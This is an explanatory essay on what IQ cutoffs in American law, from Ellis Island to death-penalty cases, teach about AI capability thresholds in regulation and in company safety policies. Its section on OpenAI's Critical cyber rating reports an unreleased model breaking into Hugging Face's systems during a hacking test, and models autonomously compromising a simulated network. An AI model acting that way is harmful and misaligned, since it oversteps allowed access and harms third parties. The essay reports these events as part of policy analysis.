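# Lessons from legal uses of intelligence-test cutoffs for AGI capability thresholds in regulation

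## What is a test-score cutoff, and what is an AI capability threshold?

A test-score cutoff is a score at which the legal consequences for the person tested change. For more than a century, American officials have used scores on mental tests to help decide who may enlist in the armed forces, who may settle in the country and, more recently, whom a state may execute. An AI capability threshold is a level of ability at which a law or company policy requires some action on an AI system, such as outside testing before release or stronger protection against theft. Lawmakers and AI companies have been writing such thresholds for only a few years, so they have little experience to draw on. The older test-score cutoffs may offer some, because they also required someone to draw a line based on an uncertain judgement about ability and then deal with the cases close to it.

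Psychologists call such a line a cut score. The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* defines it as a point on a score scale at which people begin to report, interpret or act on scores differently. The glossary of McGraw Hill's widely used textbook *Psychological Testing and Assessment* adds that a cut score is the result of judgment. A statistician can tell a legislature how many people fall below a given score, and how often the test will put someone near that score on the wrong side of it, but cannot tell it where the line should go.

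### How answers become an IQ score

The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, now in its fifth edition (WAIS-5), is one of the main intelligence tests for adults. An examiner gives one person seven short subtests over about 45 minutes and adds up the points. These raw scores mean almost nothing by themselves, since 40 points might be excellent on a hard subtest and poor on an easy one.

They get their meaning from a norm group, a sample of people whose results on the same test fix what each score stands for. Pearson's *WAIS-5 "By the numbers"* (2025) puts the size of this group at 2,020 people. The company tested them in 2023 and 2024 and matched them to the census on five demographic variables, according to Pearson's *WAIS-5 overview brochure*; the test covers ages 16 to 90. The publisher compares a person's raw scores with those of people of about the same age in the norm group, works out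 how far they lie from that age group's average, and re-expresses the distance on a scale whose average is 100. The unit of distance is the standard deviation (SD), roughly the typical gap between one person's score and the average, and the publisher sets it at 15 points. So:

IQ score = 100 + 15 × (number of SDs above or below the average)

A person at the average gets 100, and a person two SDs below it gets 100 − 30 = 70. Publishers also build the scale so that scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, on which about 2.3% of people, or one in 44, score at least two SDs below the average. The number 70 has no other basis. Florida's statute on intellectual disability and the death penalty did not contain it, because the legislature wrote "two or more standard deviations from the mean" instead. The U.S. Supreme Court calculated 70 from that phrase in *Hall v. Florida* (2014).

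An IQ score is therefore a kind of rank. A person with an IQ of 70 does not have 70% of average intelligence, because the scale has no zero point to make such a percentage meaningful. About 2.3% of the norm group will score 70 or below however well or badly the group performs, because the publisher fits the scale to the group. In a sample of 2,020, that is about 46 people, spread across an age range of more than 70 years. Publishers smooth their norms statistically, so the meaning of a score of 70 doesn't depend on those 46 people alone, but the scale is based on far less data near 70, where courts use it, than near the middle.

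A percentile gives a score's rank as the percentage of the norm group who scored at or below it. An IQ of 70 is at about the 2nd percentile and an IQ of 100 is at the 50th. The US military reports its entrance score, from the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), as a percentile. CNA, a research organisation, states in the notes to its table of recruits, *Non-Prior Service (NPS) Active Component Enlisted Accessions*, that the comparison population is American youth in 1997. The notes also list the bands the services sort scores into, from Category I (93rd percentile and up) down to Category IV (10th to 30th) and Category V (below the 10th).

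Percentiles can mislead because most people score near the middle of the bell curve, so a step of ten percentiles there covers far fewer points than a similar step at the edge. Going from the 45th to the 55th percentile takes fewer than 4 IQ points, while going from the 1st to the 10th takes about 16.

### How far to trust one score

Someone who takes an intelligence test twice will often get two different scores. The Supreme Court in *Hall* listed some of the reasons: the person's health, practice from earlier tests, the location, the examiner's demeanour, judgement calls in the scoring, lucky guesses. Psychologists handle this by splitting the observed score in two. In the notation of Leo Harvill (1991), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Standard Error of Measurement*:

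X = T + E

Here X is the score the person got, T is the true score and E is the error. The true score is the average the person would get over many independent administrations of the test. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) stresses that nobody observes a true score; psychologists define it, and the definition does not refer to a hidden real quantity of intelligence. Justice Samuel Alito made much the same point in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), writing that there is no such thing as a "real" IQ, though each person has a "true" one in the statistical sense.

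Since nobody can test the same person hundreds of times, psychologists estimate the size of the error from the results of a group. Reliability is the share of the variation in a group's scores that comes from differences in true scores. It runs from 0, where the scores are pure noise, to 1, where they contain no random error at all. The standard error of measurement (SEM), the typical distance between an observed score and the true score, follows from it:

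SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

With an SD of 15 and a reliability of 0.96, the SEM is 15 × √0.04, or 3 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the observed score falls within one SEM of the true score about 68% of the time, and within 1.96 SEMs about 95% of the time. For a person who scores 72, the 68% confidence interval is one SEM either way, or 69 to 75, and the 95% interval is about 66 to 78. Joseph Smith, the Alabama prisoner in *Hamm*, scored 72 on a test in 1998, and the examiner testified that his IQ could be as low as 69 or as high as 75.

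The leading tests do slightly better than this. The Court in *Hall* quoted average SEMs of 2.16 for the fourth edition of the Wechsler adult test and 2.30 for the fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet. Both imply a reliability of nearly 0.98. For a weaker test with a reliability of 0.72, a figure Harvill uses in an exercise, the SEM is almost 8 points and the 95% interval around a score of 72 runs from about 56 to 88.

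With an SEM of 3, a person whose true score is close to a cutoff of 70 can land on the wrong side of it. For example, a true score of 72 is 2 points, or 0.67 of an SEM, above the cutoff. If results follow a bell curve, a person with that true score will score 70 or below about a quarter of the time. Someone with a true score of 68 runs the same risk in the other direction.

Moving the cutoff does not eliminate these mistakes, because reducing one kind increases the other. Harvill imagines a programme for gifted children that is meant for pupils with a true IQ of at least 130 and uses a test with an SEM of 6. If the school admits only pupils who score above 126, it turns away 25% of the children whose true score is exactly 130. If it lowers the cutoff to 120, it turns away only 5% of them but admits more children whose true scores are below 130. NCME calls the first kind of mistake a false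 negative and the second a false positive. Which is worse depends on what happens to the people concerned, which the SEM does not measure.

The SEM describes how observed scores scatter around a known true score, but a court knows the observed score and wants the true one. The usual shortcut is to centre the interval on the observed score, as in the example above. Harvill accepts this as an approximation where reliability is high and the person is not too far from the average of a suitable comparison group, but a score of 72 is nearly two SDs below 100.

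The exact method first moves the estimate towards the group's average, because an unusually low score is more likely than not to include some bad luck. For a score of 72, the estimated true score is 100 + 0.96 × (72 − 100), or about 73.1. The error around that estimate is 3 × √0.96, or 2.9 points, slightly less than the SEM, so the 68% interval becomes roughly 70 to 76. The exact method implies about a 14% chance that the true score is 70 or lower, compared with 25% under the shortcut.

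That gap could matter a lot to a prisoner. But the better formula has a weakness, which complicates the case for courts using it.

Harvill tells users to take the average and the reliability from a group that resembles the test-taker. For a man whose school placed him in special classes as a child, that group's average may be well below 100. The correction is then smaller, and if the average is below 72, the correction lowers the estimate.

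Any SEM printed in a test manual has two further limits. It is an average over the whole scale, so the error at the cutoff may be different. Harvill cites 1985 work by Feldt and colleagues in which the largest SEM on a test, in raw points, was often more than twice the smallest. The SEM also depends on what the psychologist counted as a repeat of the test. Lee and Harris point out that a reliability estimate from a single sitting leaves out day-to-day variation, and so will probably be too high. They add that no single definition of a repeat is correct for all purposes.

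More important for the law, the SEM covers only random error. Anything that shifts a person's score in the same direction every time, such as poor reading or a knack for taking tests, counts as part of the true score. An examiner who tested people in a language they barely spoke could get very consistent results that were worthless as a measure of intelligence. Retesting can show that scores are consistent, which is called reliability, but not that they mean what their users take them to mean, which is called validity.

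### What a legal line consists of

Whoever writes a score cutoff into law has to choose the measure, the number on that measure, the consequence of falling on one side of it, and who, if anyone, may override the result. In Florida before 2014, the measure was an IQ test and the number was 70. A prisoner who scored above 70 could not be found intellectually disabled, and no judge could override that result because the state's courts refused to consider other evidence after such a score. In *Hall*, the Supreme Court objected to treating the score as final, but not to a definition based on two standard deviations below the mean.

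American law has used mental tests in this way in three main settings. Early in the twentieth century, federal law excluded immigrants with certain diagnoses, including "feeble-minded", and doctors at the Ellis Island immigration station used tests as evidence for the diagnosis. The military uses AFQT percentiles, and Congress caps the share of recruits who may come from Category IV. In death-penalty law, the Supreme Court ruled in *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002) that states may not execute people with intellectual disability, and some states then tied the definition to an IQ of 70. Only death-penalty law used a fixed IQ number, and even there the score is one element of the definition, alongside poor adaptive functioning (difficulty managing everyday life) and onset in childhood.

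### Benchmarks, thresholds and AGI

The nearest thing to an intelligence test for AI is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that developers and outside testers use to score models. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model completes. Random error affects it much as it affects a human score. A model with an even chance of completing each of 100 tasks will typically complete about 5 more or fewer than 50, a margin of 5 percentage points. Halving that margin takes 400 tasks. The main difference from an intelligence test is that a benchmark normally has no norm group. A score of 80% means that the model completed 80% of those tasks, and there is no stable population of AI systems to rank it against.

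A capability threshold is often a written description of an ability, such as giving a novice serious help towards making a biological weapon. Test results are then evidence that a model has or lacks that ability, and the threshold itself need not include a benchmark score. In that respect it resembles the old immigration law, which named diagnoses, more than it resembles a cutoff at 70.

A compute threshold is more like a fixed IQ cutoff. It is a limit on the number of calculations used to train a model, above which a law applies, and legislators use it as a stand-in for ability. The measure is fairly reliable, because a developer can estimate the number before training starts and two people counting honestly should get similar totals. It is less valid as a measure of ability, because it counts only computing power. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and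 Safeguards*, a summary of a major scientific review on the law blog Inside Privacy, attributes recent progress to better algorithms and better data as well as more computing power. According to the same summary, the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, so a threshold set at that level when every existing model was below it would now apply to some models.

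Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is harder to define than any of these. The term usually means an AI system that can match or exceed people across most intellectual work. Researchers disagree about how much work counts as "most", which people to compare the system with, and whether it must also act in the physical world. No accepted test for AGI exists, so a legislator who wanted to regulate it by name would have to choose a way to measure it as well as a threshold.

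The cutoffs also differ in the effect of a low score. A low score bars a recruit or an immigrant, so both have every reason to do their best on the test. A low score protects a prisoner from execution, so the prisoner may have a reason to do badly. An AI developer's incentives are closer to the prisoner's, because a high score for its model places burdens on the developer. But the prisoner may be executed if a test overstates their ability, whereas if a test understates a model's ability, the developer escapes a duty and everyone else bears the risk.

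## Which AI rules turn on a threshold today?

Lawmakers have so far relied on compute thresholds, while AI companies have written capability thresholds for themselves. The European Union, California and New York each use the number of calculations used to train a model to decide which developers have special duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe in their safety policies what a dangerous model could do, and promise extra protections for any model that can do it. California can now fine a large developer that breaks its own safety policy.

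### Compute thresholds in law

A developer can estimate the computing power that a training run needs with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and parts of words it learns from. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25, but less than half of California and New York's threshold of 10^26.

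Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The legal test is therefore relative ability, but regulators presume that a model meets it if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may accept or reject the argument.

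The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as having systemic risk. It considers factors such as the model's size, benchmark results and reach, and presumes that a model has a large effect on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

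California's law is simpler and more rigid. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and other material changes. The law doesn't let a developer exempt its model by showing that it is harmless, or let the state add a smaller model because it looks dangerous.

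The legislature then added a revenue test. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it sets and assesses capability thresholds for catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

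Revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations and still be subject only to the lighter duties. The legislature added the revenue test to spare small companies the paperwork. The penalties are small. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

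The requirement that developers follow their own frameworks matters more than the size of the fine suggests, because it turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. According to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for "loss of control" dangers. The state did not write that commitment and no state threshold required it, so if the allegation is right, OpenAI could have avoided the violation by promising less.

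New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold that combined 10^26 operations with a training cost of more than $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after the legislature's leaders agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The duties begin on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 the threshold is law but does not yet bind anyone.

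None of these legislatures expected its number to last, because better algorithms let developers get more ability out of the same compute. The three laws largely leave companies to decide which abilities are dangerous, which is a harder question. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for all three laws.

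### Thresholds that companies write for themselves

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. Early versions of the policy paired each level of capability with a set of protections, called an AI Safety Level. As GovAI recounts, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

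One of Anthropic's best-known thresholds applies to a model that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them. Anthropic's example of such a background is an undergraduate science degree. In May 2025 it applied the matching protections, known as ASL-3, to its model Claude Opus 4. They included filters against weapons-related requests and stronger security against theft of the model. Anthropic acted because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was over the threshold. It had not established that the model was over it, which would have been much harder.

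Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaces the company's general promise to pause with commitments to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and to have outsiders review some of them. The policy, which Anthropic describes as voluntary and "a living document", now separates what the company will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the strictest measures are in the second group.

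Anthropic lists eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from the last three months of that period. Version 3.3, effective 26 May 2026, changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anyone checking whether a model crossed an Anthropic threshold therefore needs to know which version of the threshold applied.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, a model reaches the first level for cyberattacks if it gives attackers "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to increase expected harm on a severe scale. The company runs early-warning tests with an alert level set to give it time to prepare before a model reaches the threshold. If a model reaches it, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the protections make the risk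 acceptable, and an internal governance body must approve the case before general release. The company also recommends a level of security against theft for each threshold.

The words "sufficient", "high impact" and "severe" leave room for judgement, so two careful people could apply the definition to the same test results and disagree. OpenAI's definitions are more specific but also leave room for judgement.

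OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is rated High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented one. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, far above California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion.

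A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches the threshold if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. OpenAI decides how many systems count as "many".

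One of the thresholds does contain a number. A model is Critical for self-improvement if it lets OpenAI achieve a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is making the step from its model o1 to its model o3 in four weeks. For biological weapons, OpenAI similarly measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. These years fix the baseline for comparison, somewhat like a test's norm group. The military's AFQT, for example, compares test-takers with American youth of 1997.

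A rating starts with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI chooses in advance a score that indicates a model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI staff compile the results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper work such as expert testing. The group weighs all the evidence, including how good the tests were, rather than relying on any single score. It then recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of its board oversees the decision.

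OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it must also have them during development, whether or not it plans a release. For each kind of Critical ability, OpenAI's 2025 instruction was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker protections. It would first have to confirm the release rigorously, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase, and it would have to stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's policy also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. A company can therefore change the consequences of crossing a threshold because of another company's model. No legislature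 built such a provision into the IQ cutoffs, and whether Florida could execute a man never depended on the intelligence of other prisoners.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

In April 2025 OpenAI had no model at the Critical level and expected to update its policy before it had one. The old policy was still in place on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had done well enough in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability.

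By then, a different unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives both events as reasons for slowing down. The company paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

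It is hard to say how much of this the threshold caused. OpenAI later linked the two-week pause to the Hugging Face break-in, which would have called for a response whatever Astra's rating. But two other measures do follow from the rating, because OpenAI attributes them to Astra's possible Critical ability. The company required any work involving Astra to meet its strictest security standard, and it began to monitor Astra during all tool use, instead of only during training and testing. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for whatever it covers.

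OpenAI kept developing Astra through smaller training runs under tighter controls, and it restarted the large run on 28 August. Whether that complied with the 2025 instruction depends on when OpenAI had "specified" adequate safeguards, which only OpenAI could decide. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the policy.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the rating on 1 September, still using the 2025 definition. Part of the evidence was a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known software flaws. A perfect score is weak evidence of how far a model's ability goes, and Astra might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra far outperformed the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Human experts then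 set Astra to work on a well-defended browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. These expert tests match the threshold's wording most closely, though they covered only two kinds of target and the definition requires "many" systems.

Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra after concluding that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools.

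OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first warning, even though it had given the model its highest rating. The rating changed the conditions of release, and the company decided for itself when it had met them. But later in September it held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported.

For three months the Critical rating rested mostly on OpenAI's own account. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is the institute's hardest "cyber range", a simulated company network that a model can attack without harming anyone. Its designers did not leave a way in for the model to find, as designers do in many such exercises. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute's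 technical report, adds that the network's design had been through a security review.

GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The AI Security Institute presents this as rapid progress since April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

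The model succeeded in all 12 runs. A model with a 78% chance of success on each run would do that only about one time in 20, so the true rate on this network is very probably above 78%. Repeated runs on one network can show that the result is reliable, but not that the model would do as well against other networks. IQ tests raised the same question of validity.

That point calls for caution because the simulated company was less "hardened" than the threshold requires. It had no security team watching for intruders, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a head start, as Thesis9 notes. The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, but this doesn't undermine the rating, because OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model can do and its policy calls for tests on versions that hardly ever refuse. The switched-off safeguards do matter for whether members of the public could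 get the released model to do the same thing.

OpenAI's definition of Critical has two parts, and a model has to satisfy only one. The evidence for a Critical rating is somewhat weaker on the first part, which concerns many real critical systems, and strong on the second, which concerns novel attacks given only a general goal.

The institute's finding created no new duties. OpenAI had already applied its Critical safeguards, and none of the three compute laws gives a cyber test any automatic effect. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations to reassess their resilience at once.

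### Amodei's plan for a federal law

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants Congress to make much of this compulsory. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies with access like an employee's, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and government power over the pace of development. Anthropic has taken first steps towards following the plan voluntarily.

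Each duty would have a different trigger. A commercial release would trigger the risk assessments that Anthropic has long argued for. The government could block a training run only if the run was found to be too risky. The speed limit would apply when a company built a model much stronger than its last one. The company would then have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using the new model to help build the next.

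The comparison makes the speed limit quite different from a fixed capability threshold. A company whose models improved in small steps might never have to wait, however capable they became, while a company that made one large jump would have to wait even if its new model only caught up with a competitor's. This suits Amodei's concern about a runaway process in which each model quickly builds a better one, because the size of the steps matters there. But the size of a step is hard to measure. If a model raises a benchmark score from 60% to 80% and its successor raises it to 95%, a regulator can't tell from the scores alone which improvement was larger, because the remaining tasks may be much harder than the earlier ones. In the same month, OpenAI's leaders suggested a different measure for a related purpose, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

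Amodei wants any federal bill to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He also thinks a company that complied with the law should still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who is often critical of Anthropic, agrees with him on both points but considers the company's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate". If Congress adopted the plan in this form, the thresholds in California and New York would stay in force.

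### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

No law in force uses AGI as a threshold, but a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI did, and billions of dollars depended on it. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology in return. Those rights covered only technology short of AGI. OpenAI defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", and its own board would decide when it had built one.

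This gave OpenAI the opposite incentive to the one regulation creates. It would have gained by declaring its model more capable, because Microsoft would then have lost its rights to the new technology. Microsoft reportedly received about 20% of OpenAI's sales, so the stakes grew as sales did. At $50 billion of sales a year, that share would be $10 billion.

The two companies tried several times to make the threshold workable. The Information reported in December 2024 that they had agreed in 2023 on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. A profit figure is easier to argue about in court than "most economically valuable work", but it measures commercial success rather than capability. OpenAI would fail the test if it gave a brilliant system away, and might pass it with a mediocre system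 that had a monopoly.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would receive its share of revenue until the panel did so. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last until 2032, even for models built after AGI, so a declaration would put much less at risk. The companies did not publish a test for the panel to apply.

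Six months later, OpenAI and Microsoft removed AGI from their payment terms. Under the new terms, announced in April 2026, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of how far OpenAI's technology advances. A declaration of AGI, which OpenAI had never made, would therefore not change what it owes. Microsoft keeps its licence to the models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

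The two companies ended up with a date and a sum of money, even though they had better conditions for making an AGI threshold work than any legislature will have. Only two parties had to agree, both had excellent lawyers and full access to the technical evidence, and they could renegotiate whenever they liked.

### The rules side by side

The table gives each rule as it stood in December 2026.

| Rule | Measure | Threshold | Consequence of crossing it | Who decides |
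|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute, as a presumption of high-impact capabilities | More than 10^25 operations | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | European Commission; the developer may contest |
| California SB 53 | Training compute, then revenue | More than 10^26 operations; more than $500 million a year for the fuller duties | Transparency and incident reports; larger developers must also publish and follow a safety framework | Set by statute; the attorney general enforces |
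| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Training compute and revenue | More than 10^26 operations; more than $500 million a year | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Set by statute; a new state office oversees |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Written description of ability | For example, significant help to people with basic training in making chemical or biological weapons | Protections against misuse and theft | Anthropic |
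| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Written description of ability, with test scores as evidence | For example, novel attacks on hardened targets from only a general goal (Critical) | Safeguards during development and before release; a halt until OpenAI has specified them | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Written description of ability, with early-warning tests | For example, enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add severe harm | Safety case before general release; recommended security level | Governance body inside Google DeepMind |
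| Amodei's plan (a proposal) | Release, assessed risk, and the gain in ability over the last model | For the speed limit, a "much stronger" model | For the speed limit, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before the model helps build the next | Congress would have to settle this |
| OpenAI–Microsoft contract | Until April 2026, a declaration of AGI | Most economically valuable work; later, reportedly, about $100 billion in profits | Formerly an end to some of Microsoft's rights and payments; now no effect on payments | OpenAI's board; from October 2025, also an expert panel |

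## What happened when early intelligence tests were used on immigrants and recruits?

In the 1910s, American doctors and psychologists gave mental tests to immigrants at Ellis Island and about 1.7 million soldiers. The immigration authorities wanted to know whether newcomers could support themselves, and the army wanted to know whether recruits could learn to be soldiers. The tests measured how well people answered questions and solved puzzles, often through an interpreter or in a crowded hall. Most doctors and officers who decided individual cases treated a low score as a reason to examine the person again. The worst mistakes came from people who used the scores to judge whole nations.

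### From "idiot" to "moron"

Congress barred "idiots" from immigrating in 1882 and added "imbeciles" and "feeble-minded persons" in 1907. Doctors then used these words for degrees of intellectual disability, from the most severe to the mildest, but Congress did not define them. The 1907 act also barred people with any mental or physical defect that might affect their ability to earn a living, which was one of Congress's main concerns. Immigrants could not appeal if a board of officials rejected them because a doctor had certified them as feeble-minded.

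Psychologists soon offered a more exact definition. In France, Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon had arranged test questions by the age at which most children could answer them. A person who did as well as an average eight-year-old had a "mental age" of eight. In 1910 Henry Goddard, director of research at a training school for the feeble-minded in Vineland, New Jersey, proposed defining idiots as people with a mental age of two or less and imbeciles as people with a mental age of three to seven. He invented the word "moron" for people with a mental age of eight to twelve.

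Doctors at Ellis Island hardly needed a test to recognise the people then classed as "idiots" and "imbeciles", but those classed as "morons" were harder to identify. Congress never wrote Goddard's cutoff, a mental age of twelve, into the statute, so doctors were free to ignore a test result.

### How doctors examined immigrants

US Public Health Service doctors made the diagnosis in stages, as one of their surgeons described in *Mental Examination of Immigrants* (Mullan, 1917). Passengers who had travelled without a cabin filed past two doctors, who looked for disease and odd behaviour and asked at least half the passengers a question or a simple sum. A doctor who suspected a mental defect chalked an X on the person's coat. The doctors set aside about nine in 100 passengers as mental suspects.

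In a separate room, another doctor then gave each suspect a brief test of counting, addition and copying. He released most of them the same day and held one or two of the nine for a full examination, which began at least 24 hours after they had landed.

Howard Knox, a doctor at Ellis Island from 1912 to 1916, devised the copying task, called the Cube Test. The examiner laid four cubes in a row, tapped them in some order with a fifth, and asked the immigrant to repeat the taps. The sequences got harder as the test went on. Knox and his colleagues also used wooden puzzles, such as a face in profile that the immigrant had to put together. These tests needed no reading and very little talk, so they avoided the most obvious fault of the Binet questions, which assumed some schooling and a shared language. But someone who had never taken a test or handled a puzzle might still do badly for that reason.

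Mullan described an imaginary group of immigrants that he considered typical. Ships bring 2,500 steerage passengers, and the doctors hold 40 of them. They release 24 after a short examination the next day. A second doctor sees each of the other 16 for 20 to 60 minutes. After that, one has gone to the hospital as possibly insane and six remain for a third examination. There, the doctor is unsure about an Italian man who has improved, and releases him. The doctors eventually certify the other five, or one passenger in 500, as feeble-minded.

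Ellis Island's doctors also issued few mental certificates, with 108 in June, July and August 1916, including those for insanity. They generally did not certify anyone as feeble-minded before a third examination. Mullan insisted that they did not base a certificate on failure in a particular test or on a particular mental age. They looked for memory, reasoning, common knowledge and ability to learn that were all distinctly below normal.

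The doctors at Ellis Island also held the first full examination in front of a group, so that people could watch others attempt the same tasks. The doctors were looking for people who could not learn, so they treated improvement as evidence that a person could, whereas a modern examiner would worry that watching others had spoiled the scores.

The procedure still had serious faults. Doctors chose the sums by sex, age and nationality. They asked a northern Italian girl who looked as if she had been to school to add 14 and 15, but an illiterate man from the south to add 8 and 9. This roughly allowed for education, but it depended on stereotypes. Mullan thought that an Englishman who answered questions like an Irishman would arouse suspicion of mental illness. The low numbers are evidence that the doctors were cautious, but they do not show that the diagnoses were accurate. Nobody checked the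 diagnoses against later life, because the people whom the doctors certified had no chance to show whether they could earn a living in America.

### Goddard's "two in five"

Goddard thought that the doctors were missing many people. In 1913 his staff spent two and a half months testing at Ellis Island, and he published the results in 1917. According to a magazine summary, The Survey's *Two Immigrants Out Of Five Feebleminded* (1917), his staff waited until the government doctors had removed everyone they recognised as defective, then removed the people who seemed obviously intelligent, and tested some of those who were left.

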